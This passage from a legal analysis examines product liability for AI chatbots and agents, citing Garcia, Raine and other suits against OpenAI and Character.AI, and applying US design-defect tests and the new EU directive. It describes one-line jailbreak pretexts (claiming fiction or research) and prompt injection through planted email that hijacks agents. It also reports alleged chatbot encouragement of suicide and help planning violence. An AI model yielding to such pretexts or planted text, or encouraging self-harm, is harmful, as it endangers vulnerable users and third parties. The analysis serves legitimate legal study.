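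The leading ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to Character.AI chatbots that imitated *Game of Thrones* characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that a chatbot is software, not a tangible good.

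Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. She relied partly on a Florida case in which a pedestrian's lawyers, so to speak, had sued the map and not the driver: 

a Lyft driver had struck the plaintiff, who claimed that Lyft's app was defective and had distracted the driver. The trial court in that case treated the app as a product because the claim concerned the app itself and not any idea it conveyed. Conway likewise held that Character.AI was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content.

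Complaints about persuadability fall on both sides of this line. A complaint that a chatbot wrote something cruel is about expression, while a complaint that its safeguards weaken over a long conversation is about design, even though the harm still comes through words. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". A vendor could object that this turns nearly any complaint about content into one about design. But nobody at the company chose the particular words, as an author chooses the words of a book, so the design is a natural place to look for fault. The case of the hijacked agent is easier, because sending a file to a stranger doesn't express an idea.

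The company also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, which leaves the defence open for later cases. The litigation over social media addiction gives plaintiffs some support. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* describes a ruling that rejected Meta's post-trial arguments and distinguished liability for content from liability for a platform's design features.

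### The cases since *Garcia*

Lawyers disagree about how much *Garcia* decided. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open, while Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) presents the case as proof that courts are extending a design-centred analysis to chatbots. The order's wording supports Chambers' reading, but the order is a weak precedent. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and no jury or appeals court examined them because the parties settled in January 2026 (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The law professor Eric Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope".

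Character.AI has since gone bankrupt, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in October in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The bankruptcy makes another part of Conway's order more useful to plaintiffs. She allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, on the theory that Google had contributed technology to the chatbot's model and substantially participated in building the model into the app. A component maker can be liable if its part was defective and caused the harm. Someone injured by a small deployer's agent might therefore be able to sue the developer of the agent's underlying model.

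The most important pending litigation is the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) in San Francisco Superior Court, which coordinated twelve lawsuits in February (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. In one suit, the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin blames his suicide on ChatGPT after its upgrade to GPT-4o (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025). Four more families or individuals sued in October, and their lawyers expect those cases to join the others (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

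When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. No judge in the coordinated cases appears to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product. A federal suit over a killing by a ChatGPT user is also going ahead, but the ruling Courthouse News reported addressed only whether it could proceed alongside a similar state case.

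California's earlier social media decisions disagree on whether a platform is a product. In 2023 one state judge found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product", while a federal judge there examined each function separately and compared some of them to tangible property. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the product liability claims but let negligence claims continue. A judge could do the same with ChatGPT, in which case the families could still sue but would have to prove carelessness. In *Garcia*, Conway found that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk they could control.

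### What an ordinary user expects

If a model is a product, the plaintiff must still show that its design is defective. States use two main tests for this. Under the older one, from the *Restatement (Second)* of 1965, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Florida's Supreme Court kept this test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and declined to make plaintiffs prove that a safer design existed. California allows either test, but its Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that jurors may use consumer expectations only if they can judge from everyday experience how safely the product should perform.

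The self-harm case is strong under this test. A user who sees a chatbot recommend a suicide hotline in its first answer has no reason to expect the opposite a hundred messages later, and few users will have read OpenAI's blog post about safeguards weakening in long conversations. A vendor's advertising can also raise expectations. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix, their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. Those suits are mostly about deception, but the same advertisements could help a family show what it expected.

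The consumer expectations test has a weakness: bad publicity helps the vendor. The more people read about chatbots that gave in to persuasion, the less an ordinary consumer expects of them. A court that applied the test strictly would therefore find a chatbot defective in 2024 but an equally dangerous one acceptable in 2027.

In the case of the hijacked agent, most office workers would be surprised that a stranger could give their assistant orders by email. Their employer's security staff would not be surprised, and a vendor would argue that the company, as the buyer, is the consumer whose expectations count. A California judge might also decide that jurors have no everyday sense of how safely an agent should handle outside email, in which case the outcome would depend on the second test.

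### Comparing the design with a safer one

The second test, risk-utility, weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. Section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third)* treats a design as defective if its foreseeable risks "could have been reduced or avoided by the adoption of a reasonable alternative design" and leaving that alternative out made the product "not reasonably safe". The plaintiff usually needs an expert to describe the alternative, but doesn't have to build it. The court considers what the safer version would have cost, how much usefulness it would have sacrificed, and how likely and serious the harm was. California's version favors plaintiffs more. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once they show that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

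In the self-harm case, the family could propose a filter that checks the whole conversation instead of the latest message, or a rule that ends the conversation and directs the user to a person. According to Mondaq, the plaintiffs in *Raine*, a well-known suit against OpenAI, already allege that ChatGPT failed to disengage. OpenAI's 2026 updates for recognising risk that builds up gradually suggest that such a design is feasible. In federal court, a plaintiff generally can't use a later improvement to prove a defect, but the court may admit it to show feasibility if the maker disputes that. California's courts don't apply this restriction to strict liability claims.

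OpenAI could answer that a more cautious model would also harm some users. It would interrupt novelists and nurses, and it might cut off distressed people who were getting some comfort from the conversation. Causation is also difficult to prove, since a suicide seldom has a single cause and the family must show that the safer design would probably have made a difference.

The costs and benefits are easier to put in dollars for the hijacked agent. In an invented example, attackers send 10,000 planted texts a year to a vendor's office agents. Of these, 8% succeed, and each success costs somebody $5,000, for a total of $4 million. A filter would cut the success rate to 2% and the losses to $1 million. It would save $3 million a year but cost $3.5 million in fees and wrongly blocked work, so leaving it out is not a defect under this test.

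If each incident costs $10,000 instead, the filter still costs $3.5 million but saves $6 million, so the answer reverses. The break-even point is about $5,833 per incident, so two honest experts who estimate the average loss at $5,000 and $6,000 would reach opposite conclusions.

The plaintiff can also choose which alternative design to propose. Suppose the vendor could instead make the agent ask for approval before sending a file to a new recipient. This would let more attacks through than the filter, but would cost much less.

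| Invented design | Successful attacks | Losses at $5,000 each | Cost of the safeguard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As sold | 800 | $4 million | None | $4 million |
| With the filter | 200 | $1 million | $3.5 million | $4.5 million |
| With the approval step | 300 | $1.5 million | $1 million | $2.5 million |

The agent is now defective even at $5,000 per incident, because the vendor omitted a safeguard that would have cost $1 million and saved $2.5 million. A vendor that proves its filter would cost more than it saved can still lose to a plaintiff who proposes a cheaper safeguard.

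Real cases will rarely be this simple. Attackers adapt, and if they learned to beat the filter 5% of the time, it would save only $1.5 million. Jurors also don't have to follow a cost-benefit calculation. One that seems sensible for stolen files could seem callous for deaths, and few vendors would want to show a jury the dollar value they had assigned to a teenager's life.

### The objection that every model can be fooled

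A persuadable model can be defective under section 2(b) even though, as vendors can point out, no general model is immune to persuasion. The section requires only a safer design, and some models already resist the same attacks better than others. Similarly, a car with a badly placed fuel tank can be defective even though every car can crash.

A second version of the objection is stronger. The product is meant to follow instructions in plain language, and a plaintiff can't demand a design that removes a product's basic function. A chatbot that ignored its users would be safe from jailbreaks but useless. Similarly, a plaintiff who points to a rival model has to show that its safeguards make it safer, not merely that it can do less. A proposal to require approval before an agent sends files out easily survives this objection because the agent remains useful, but a demand that a chatbot never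 discuss suicide probably doesn't.

A plaintiff must also prove causation, which is harder when the safer design is only a modest improvement. In the invented example, the filter would have stopped 600 of the 800 successful attacks, so the chance that it would have stopped any particular one is 75%. This assumes that any attack that gets past the filter would also have succeeded without it. A 75% chance meets the usual civil standard of more likely than not. If the filter had cut the success rate only from 8% to 5%, the chance would be 37.5%, and each victim would lose, even though the filter would have prevented 300 successful attacks a year. A plaintiff can get better evidence by saving the planted text and running it many times against the safer design.

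### The duty to warn

Under section 2(c) of the Restatement, a product is also defective if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced its risks and their absence leaves it not reasonably safe. In *Garcia*, the mother said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway let the claim proceed. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida also said that, under state law, a plaintiff who never read the product's warnings, or who already knew the danger, can't claim that a missing warning caused the injury.

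A notice that safeguards weaken in long conversations could help a parent decide whether to allow an app, but it would help a distressed adult less late at night. In any case, under the Restatement, a warning is no substitute for a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted, so a vendor can't fix the design defect in the self-harm case by adding a sentence to its terms of service.

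Warnings are more useful for the hijacked agent, because a deployer can respond by restricting its permissions. Vendors do publish such warnings, which weakens a deployer's claim that it wasn't warned. The people named in the stolen files never see these warnings. Many states also recognise a duty to warn after the sale. This duty suits models well because the vendor can alert every customer within hours when somebody invents a much better attack, whereas a ladder maker may not know who owns its ladders.

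Some of the lawsuits involve a different duty, the duty to warn other people about a dangerous user. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI denies having this duty (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That dispute belongs with the questions about misuse and crime.

### When the only loss is money

A company whose AI agent obeyed a stranger's email may prove everything above and still recover nothing in tort. Under the economic loss rule, a buyer generally can't use product liability to recover purely financial losses. It has to show that the product hurt a person or damaged other property. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a shipping case that many state courts have followed, the US Supreme Court denied tort damages to companies whose ships' turbines had damaged only themselves. The companies could have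 bargained for a better warranty or a lower price, and the court didn't want to use tort law to change the terms they had agreed to.

Most customer claims over hijacked agents fall under this rule. If the agent sends a confidential bid to a competitor and the company loses a contract, nobody is hurt and the original file is intact. The $5,000 losses in the invented example are probably of the same kind, so the agent's design could be defective and customers still couldn't collect product liability damages. They would have to rely on their contracts, which may cap the vendor's liability. The privacy association IAPP notes that software vendors have long protected themselves with warranty disclaimers and contractual limits.

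The rule doesn't bar every claim. It doesn't apply if a hijacked agent changes a patient's medication and the patient falls ill. If the agent deletes files instead of copying them, the owner can argue that it damaged other property, but courts disagree about whether data counts. Courts often allow fraud claims too, so a vendor that lied about its test results has less protection.

The law is less settled for people whose records were in the stolen files, because they had no contract with the vendor and no chance to bargain. According to IAPP, a federal judge in litigation over a breach at the hotel company Marriott found that its technology provider, Accenture, owed Marriott's customers an independent duty of care to prevent the breach. A significant factor was Accenture's close involvement in running the compromised security systems. A deployer that manages a clinic's agent day to day is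 more like Accenture than a developer that only supplies the model.

*Prompt Injection* (Millendorf, 2026), a lawyer's advice to clients, calls susceptibility to prompt injection a "critical flaw" in today's models. It says it isn't clear whether a failure to test for this flaw would lead to liability for negligence, for a defective product or under laws that don't exist yet. The economic loss rule is a major reason to doubt that a product liability claim would succeed. The rule makes good sense between two large companies with lawyers, but it is harder to defend when the buyer is a small clinic that clicked "accept" on terms it couldn't change.

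The self-harm case escapes the rule entirely, since a death or an injury is the kind of loss product liability exists to compensate.

### Bills that would define AI as a product

Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify them as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers in federal court. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include chatbots and office agents. Its design provision resembles section 2(b), so a plaintiff would generally still need to show a reasonable alternative design.

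As introduced, the bill would help plaintiffs more in the hijacked-agent case than in self-harm cases. It counts financial injury as a harm, whereas the economic loss rule mostly excludes such injury, and it restricts contract terms that limit a developer's liability. Families suing over self-harm would be certain that the AI system counts as a product, but they would still have to prove causation and show that a better design was possible.

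The bill doesn't appear to have passed either chamber. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

California has enacted a narrower law, AB 316. Since January 2026, it has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't define a model as a product, and defendants can still dispute causation. OpenAI therefore can't defend the San Francisco cases by arguing that ChatGPT acted on its own, but it can argue that a safer design would not have prevented a particular death.

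## Misuse: when the user or a criminal did the persuading

A family may prove that a safer chatbot was possible and still recover nothing, because the vendor can argue that someone else caused the harm. When persuasion is involved, the vendor can always blame the persuader, whether that was a user who kept pressing the model until it complied or a stranger who planted the text. American courts have several rules for deciding how much that person's conduct matters, all developed for more ordinary products.

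### How the rules work for a car

Carmakers tell drivers in the manual to obey the speed limit, but they know that many won't. Because this misuse is foreseeable, they have to allow for it, for instance with a fuel tank that survives a fast collision. Under California's model jury instructions, misuse defeats a product liability claim only if it was "so highly extraordinary" that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, which would probably include deliberately driving a car into a lake.

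Comparative fault divides a loss between the people who contributed to it. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a driver died after he was thrown from his car when its door came open in a crash. His family blamed the door latch, and General Motors replied that he had been drinking and hadn't worn his seat belt. California's Supreme Court held that jurors could reduce the damages by the victim's share of the fault, even under strict liability. For example, if they valued the loss at $4 million and his share at 25%, the family would get $3 million. Under Florida's harsher rule, in force since 2023, a victim who was more than half to blame generally recovers nothing.

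A superseding cause is a later act so independent of the defendant's original fault that the defendant isn't liable for the resulting harm. If an arsonist burns a parked car, a fuel tank designed badly for collisions probably isn't a legal cause of the loss. But under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second)*, a later act, even a crime, doesn't excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

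People also have no general duty to protect strangers from other people's crimes, so a carmaker has no duty to stop bank robbers from using its cars to escape. There are exceptions for special relationships, such as between therapist and patient, and for defendants whose own conduct increased the risk. Hyundai and Kia sold millions of cars without an immobiliser, a common anti-theft device, and videos on social media showed how to start them with a USB cable. In 2023 a federal judge in California, ruling at an early stage of the case, let cities sue the companies over the wave of thefts that followed. A widely shared jailbreak is similar because it also shows many people how to exploit a product's weak safeguards.

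### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. The *First Amended Complaint* by his parents' lawyers, Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT gave him detailed information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

According to the complaint, the user could persuade ChatGPT with a single sentence. ChatGPT had offered to help with the subject if he was asking for a piece of writing. When it then responded to a question by pointing him to crisis resources, he said he was building a character, and it answered. If that is accurate, the model had suggested the excuse that got round its own safeguard. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT often gave no warning at all, even in a first exchange.

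The parents also rely on OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Their lawyers cite test results from the documentation for GPT-5, a later model. GPT-4o, the model Raine used, handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly every time when testers asked single questions, but only 73.5% of the time in conversations with several rounds.

Yet the complaint calls OpenAI's explanation that its safeguards weakened a distraction. It mainly alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI dropped a rule that ChatGPT should refuse outright to discuss self-harm, and told it not to "change or quit the conversation". OpenAI can blame the user for misuse if the safeguards gave way under the user's pressure, but that defence is weaker if OpenAI had instructed the model to keep talking, because the user then had much less to evade.

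In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI attributed any "cause" of the harm to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the filing, ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and he had told it that he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively.

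The 100 referrals support both sides, because they are evidence that the safeguards often worked and that the danger was recognisable from the conversation. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ever ended a conversation. ChatGPT did refuse requests for copyrighted text, which the firm cites as proof that OpenAI knew how to make it refuse firmly.

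Some older law supports OpenAI. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, with exceptions for defendants who had custody of the person or had caused the mental state that led to the death. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. Like the pastors, ChatGPT isn't a licensed therapist. But the Raines allege that it supplied instructions and encouragement, which goes well beyond failing to make a referral.

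Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* lists OpenAI's other defences, including comparative fault and Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Comparative fault would assign part of the blame to a suicidal teenager, which is legally awkward and unattractive to a jury. New Jersey's Supreme Court held in *Cowan v. Doering* (1988) that a hospital couldn't blame a suicidal patient for the act its staff were supposed to prevent. The Raines could apply the same reasoning to a safeguard against self-harm, although a hospital has far more control over a patient than OpenAI has over a user.

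### Terms of use as a defence

OpenAI also relies on its terms of use. According to Particle.news, the company says the terms require parental consent for users under 18 and prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its guardrails. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a repost of an NBC News article, reports that the company also cites a clause limiting its liability.

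The terms offer limited protection as a contract. Under section 18 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a seller of a new product can't use a disclaimer or waiver to defeat an otherwise valid claim for injury to a person. Minors can also cancel most contracts they make, and a bystander whom a user harms never agreed to the terms.

OpenAI's terms have more force as instructions, like the carmaker's advice about speed. A user who knowingly ignores them may bear some of the fault. But a rule against bypassing guardrails is also evidence that OpenAI expected people to try, which makes it hard for the company to call the attempt unforeseeable.

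### Whether a maker can fail to foresee what its safeguard is for

A developer that trains a chatbot to refuse suicidal users has foreseen that suicidal users will ask for help to die. If it also bans jailbreaks in its terms and pays researchers to find them, it has foreseen that some users will persist. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, so a vendor doesn't need to have predicted the exact words. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October allege that some of its guardrails are easy to circumvent, as Bernard and Hendrix report.

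The plaintiffs' lawyers can also ask for internal evidence of what a vendor foresaw. Chambers notes that even a defendant who eventually wins may first have to disclose its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments. A test report listing "I'm writing a novel" as an excuse that works would make the misuse defence very difficult. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had new tests simulating long conversations about mental health (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026), so future plaintiffs will probably ask for those results too.

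The vendor's best reply is that it can foresee an evasion without promising to prevent it. A carmaker that fits an immobiliser knows some thieves will defeat it, but the carmaker isn't liable for every stolen car. If it were, makers would have a reason to leave safeguards out.

This reply is sound, but it shows only that a maker can foresee misuse and still have done enough about it. That is a matter for the design tests and doesn't make the misuse unforeseeable. Courts could avoid much confusion by asking how much effort the evasion took. If a one-line pretext worked, that suggests a better safeguard was available. Seven hours of work by an expert suggests that the existing safeguard was reasonable. It also weakens the claim on causation, since someone that determined might have found the same information elsewhere.

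The one-line pretext also appears outside *Raine*. OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026) describes a 16-year-old in England who got past ChatGPT's safeguards by saying his questions were for research.

### The other San Francisco cases

*Raine* is one of the coordinated *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, which grew from 12 in February to 33 by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the plaintiffs' summary of eight early cases. Five of these involved the deaths of people aged between 16 and 48.

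Several of these suits describe no persuasion by the user. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes messages in which Zane Shamblin told ChatGPT that it was time to end his life, and ChatGPT replied with an approving farewell. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, also died by suicide. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. In two more of the firm's cases, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic.

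If those accounts are accurate, a misuse defence is weak, because the users were only chatting. But the suits are also weaker evidence about persuadability. A model that volunteers harmful ideas is faulty even if nobody can persuade it to do anything, and a developer could fix either fault without fixing the other.

### When the user is a criminal

A widow is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, Law360 reports. The widow replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A survivor had filed a second federal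 suit in August (Sutton 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

The argument about warnings is strong, because failing to report a stranger's plans is an omission, and the law rarely punishes omissions. But the argument doesn't fully answer a claim that the product itself helped. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station's contest had sent teenagers racing across Los Angeles, and one of them forced another car off the road. California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its own conduct had created the danger. Florida courts don't have to follow that case, but Judge Conway reasoned similarly under Florida law in *Garcia*, when she found that releasing Character.AI created a foreseeable risk.

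The widow would still have to prove that ChatGPT's answers made a difference. If the gunman asked innocent-looking questions with answers available in any library, a better safeguard might have changed nothing. If he stated his purpose and the model helped anyway, it is much easier to blame the design.

How courts divide fault could also matter. Florida's Supreme Court held in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997) that jurors couldn't reduce a negligent store's liability by assigning part of the fault to the man who shot a customer in its car park. The legislature has since changed the rule for property owners, but not for defendants in general, so an AI developer found negligent in Florida might have to pay a gunman's share of the damages as well as its own.

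A suit filed in November 2026 alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband, then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her kill him and get away with it, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. The reported allegations don't describe her arguing the model out of a refusal. If ChatGPT helped to create the motive as well as the plan, OpenAI would find it harder to present her decision as independent.

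OpenAI has described a different pattern in the suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight people. The plaintiffs accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. In a motion to dismiss filed on 7 December, OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused more than 1,800 times and had suggested over 500 times that the shooter get professional help, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It also denied having a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient threatens an identifiable person.

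The 1,800 refusals are good evidence against aiding and abetting, which generally requires knowingly helping. They are less clearly a defence to negligence, because when a user keeps coming back after hundreds of refusals, the company has reason to suspend the account or have a person review it. The refusals also don't show what ChatGPT said when it didn't refuse, which the two sides dispute.

The table shows how far persuasion features in each suit. The descriptions are claims by the parties, not findings.

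| Suit | Who was hurt or threatened | Whether the user had to persuade ChatGPT | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Raine* | The user | Sometimes, with a one-line pretext; often not | Coordinated in San Francisco |
| Shamblin | The user | No, it allegedly encouraged him | Coordinated in San Francisco |
| Habib | The user | No, it allegedly raised the ideas itself | Coordinated in San Francisco |
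| Florida State | People the gunman shot | No evasion reported | No reported ruling on the motion to dismiss |
| Murder plot | The user's husband | No evasion reported | Recently filed |
| Tumbler Ridge | People the shooter attacked | Disputed; OpenAI counts over 1,800 refusals | Motion to dismiss just filed |

No judge in these cases appears to have decided whether the user's conduct relieves OpenAI of liability. Bot Mutiny reports that a judge in the Tumbler Ridge litigation refused to keep the shooter's chats entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions.

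### When an outsider plants the text

A user who asks an office assistant to summarise the morning's email is using it for its intended purpose, even if an outsider hijacks it. A vendor claiming misuse therefore has to blame the outsider.

The outsider is usually a criminal, and an unforeseen crime can be a superseding cause. But vendors publish warnings about planted text and train their models to ignore it. If a deployer nevertheless lets an agent read strangers' email and send files anywhere, the design is careless because such an attack is likely, and Section 449 then supports liability. A vendor has a better argument if the attacker used a new technique that reasonable testing wouldn't have found, or had first broken into the company's network.

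The developer may also blame the deployer for giving the agent too many permissions. That argument is good if the developer clearly warned against doing so. It is weaker if the agent came with every permission switched on, because the developer could easily foresee that a busy clinic would keep the default settings.

Suppose a planted message makes a clinic's agent change a prescription, and the patient suffers $100,000 in medical costs and $200,000 in pain and distress. A California jury assigns 60% of the fault to the attacker, whom nobody can find, and 40% to the deployer. Under the state's rules, each defendant can be liable for all the economic loss but only for its own share of the pain and distress. The deployer would owe $100,000 for the medical costs and $80,000 for the pain and distress, or $180,000 in total. Blaming the attacker reduces the deployer's liability but doesn't eliminate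 it, and the patient bears the remaining $120,000.

### What AB 316 rules out

California's AB 316 removes one possible defence, that the AI acted autonomously. A deployer whose agent deletes a customer's records can't defend itself by arguing that the agent was a separate wrongdoer.

Persuadability usually gives defendants the opposite argument, that a person made the model do it. AB 316 does not bar that argument. It expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people. OpenAI can therefore still argue that Raine misused ChatGPT, and a deployer can blame whoever planted an email that manipulated its model.

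AB 316 also creates no new duty and doesn't say how to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer. It may not apply to the earliest San Francisco cases, because it took effect in January 2026, after Raine and Shamblin had died, and California courts presume that a new statute doesn't change the legal consequences of past conduct. The families could answer that the law only limits what a defendant may plead, and so applies to any trial held from now on.

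## Defectiveness under the European Union's product rules

If a hijacked agent changes a patient's prescription in California, the patient may lose part of the damages because nobody can find the attacker. The European Union's new product liability law doesn't allow that reduction. It also explicitly treats software as a product, while American courts are still debating whether it is one. But the law compensates only certain kinds of loss, which exclude most of what a business loses to a hijacked agent.

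### The changeover on 9 December 2026

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 directive. Like its predecessor, it makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. The law firm Covington (2025) expects it to bring more claims, partly because it covers software and more kinds of damage.

A directive sets goals that the Union's 27 member states must meet through their own laws, and this one gave them until 9 December 2026 to do so. It originally covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 directive continued to cover products placed on the market before that date. Neither would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, published in May 2026, closed the gap by changing the phrase to "after 8 December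 2026".

Many states were running behind in writing the directive into national law. According to *EU Product Liability Directive*, a count by the law firm Reed Smith from about August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

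A chatbot that reached the market in 2025 stays under the old directive unless its maker substantially modifies it. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, an update is a substantial modification if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also raises the risk or changes the hazard. Letting a chatbot send email for the first time probably meets both conditions. Replacing its model with one that is harder to fool may not, because this lowers the risk. A vendor could argue that the old directive still applies after such a replacement, while a claimant would argue that the new model makes the chatbot a new product.

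### The chatbot and its words

According to the directive's recitals, its explanatory preamble, software is a product however the customer gets it, including as an online service. The developer of a chatbot is therefore a manufacturer, and so is a deployer that builds an agent, even a clinic that builds one for its own use. A clinic that only subscribes to someone else's agent is not a manufacturer.

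Information, however, is not a product. *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old directive, concerned an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

A vendor would cite that case if a chatbot encouraged a suicidal user. The comparison is imperfect because the newspaper printed one fixed text, while a chatbot computes each answer from what the user has typed. According to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution", and people may expect its algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour. A complaint that safeguards weaken over a long conversation concerns how the software runs, so the earlier case should not defeat it, but no ruling under the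 new directive has settled this.

The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a paid agent on a model supplied this way, an injured person can sue the company but not the model's developer.

### The safety a person is entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that Union or national law requires. Courts consider what the public at large may expect, not what one customer hoped for. The word "entitled" makes the test partly a judgement about what people deserve. News reports that chatbots are easily manipulated may therefore lead users to predict less safety without reducing the safety they are entitled to expect.

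Article 7 lists circumstances for courts to consider, including the product's design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, its ability to learn after sale, and "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". A claimant doesn't have to present a safer design, though many American courts require one. Under the same article, the existence of a better product isn't enough on its own to make another one defective. A rival's lower attack success rate is therefore useful evidence of what the public is entitled to expect, but it can't prove a defect by itself.

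In the self-harm case, the family would first argue that the use was foreseeable. Under the recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the predictable behaviour of children. A distressed user who keeps talking to a chatbot easily fits that description. If the vendor markets the chatbot as a companion for teenagers, teenagers' particular needs count too. A warning that safeguards may weaken wouldn't protect the vendor, because warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

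The recitals apply more directly to the hijacked agent. Under them, a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective, for example when the product fails to meet safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. This is limited to vulnerabilities that affect safety. An agent that can change prescriptions endangers patients if strangers can steer it, but one that can only rearrange a sales team's calendar may be insecure without being unsafe.

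One finding of defect could help many other claimants. Under the recitals, a court should be able to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The recitals cite life-sustaining medical devices as products that need to be especially safe. Every copy of a model version has the same weights, so a claimant could argue that the whole version is a single series. A vendor would reply that deployers use those weights with different filters and permissions.

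### Presumptions for the injured person

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 9 makes this easier by requiring a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible. The family in the self-harm case could ask for the vendor's tests of long conversations, and the court could order the vendor to compile them in an understandable form. Courts must keep such orders proportionate and can protect trade secrets.

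Under Article 10, a court presumes that the product is defective if any of these is true:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose;
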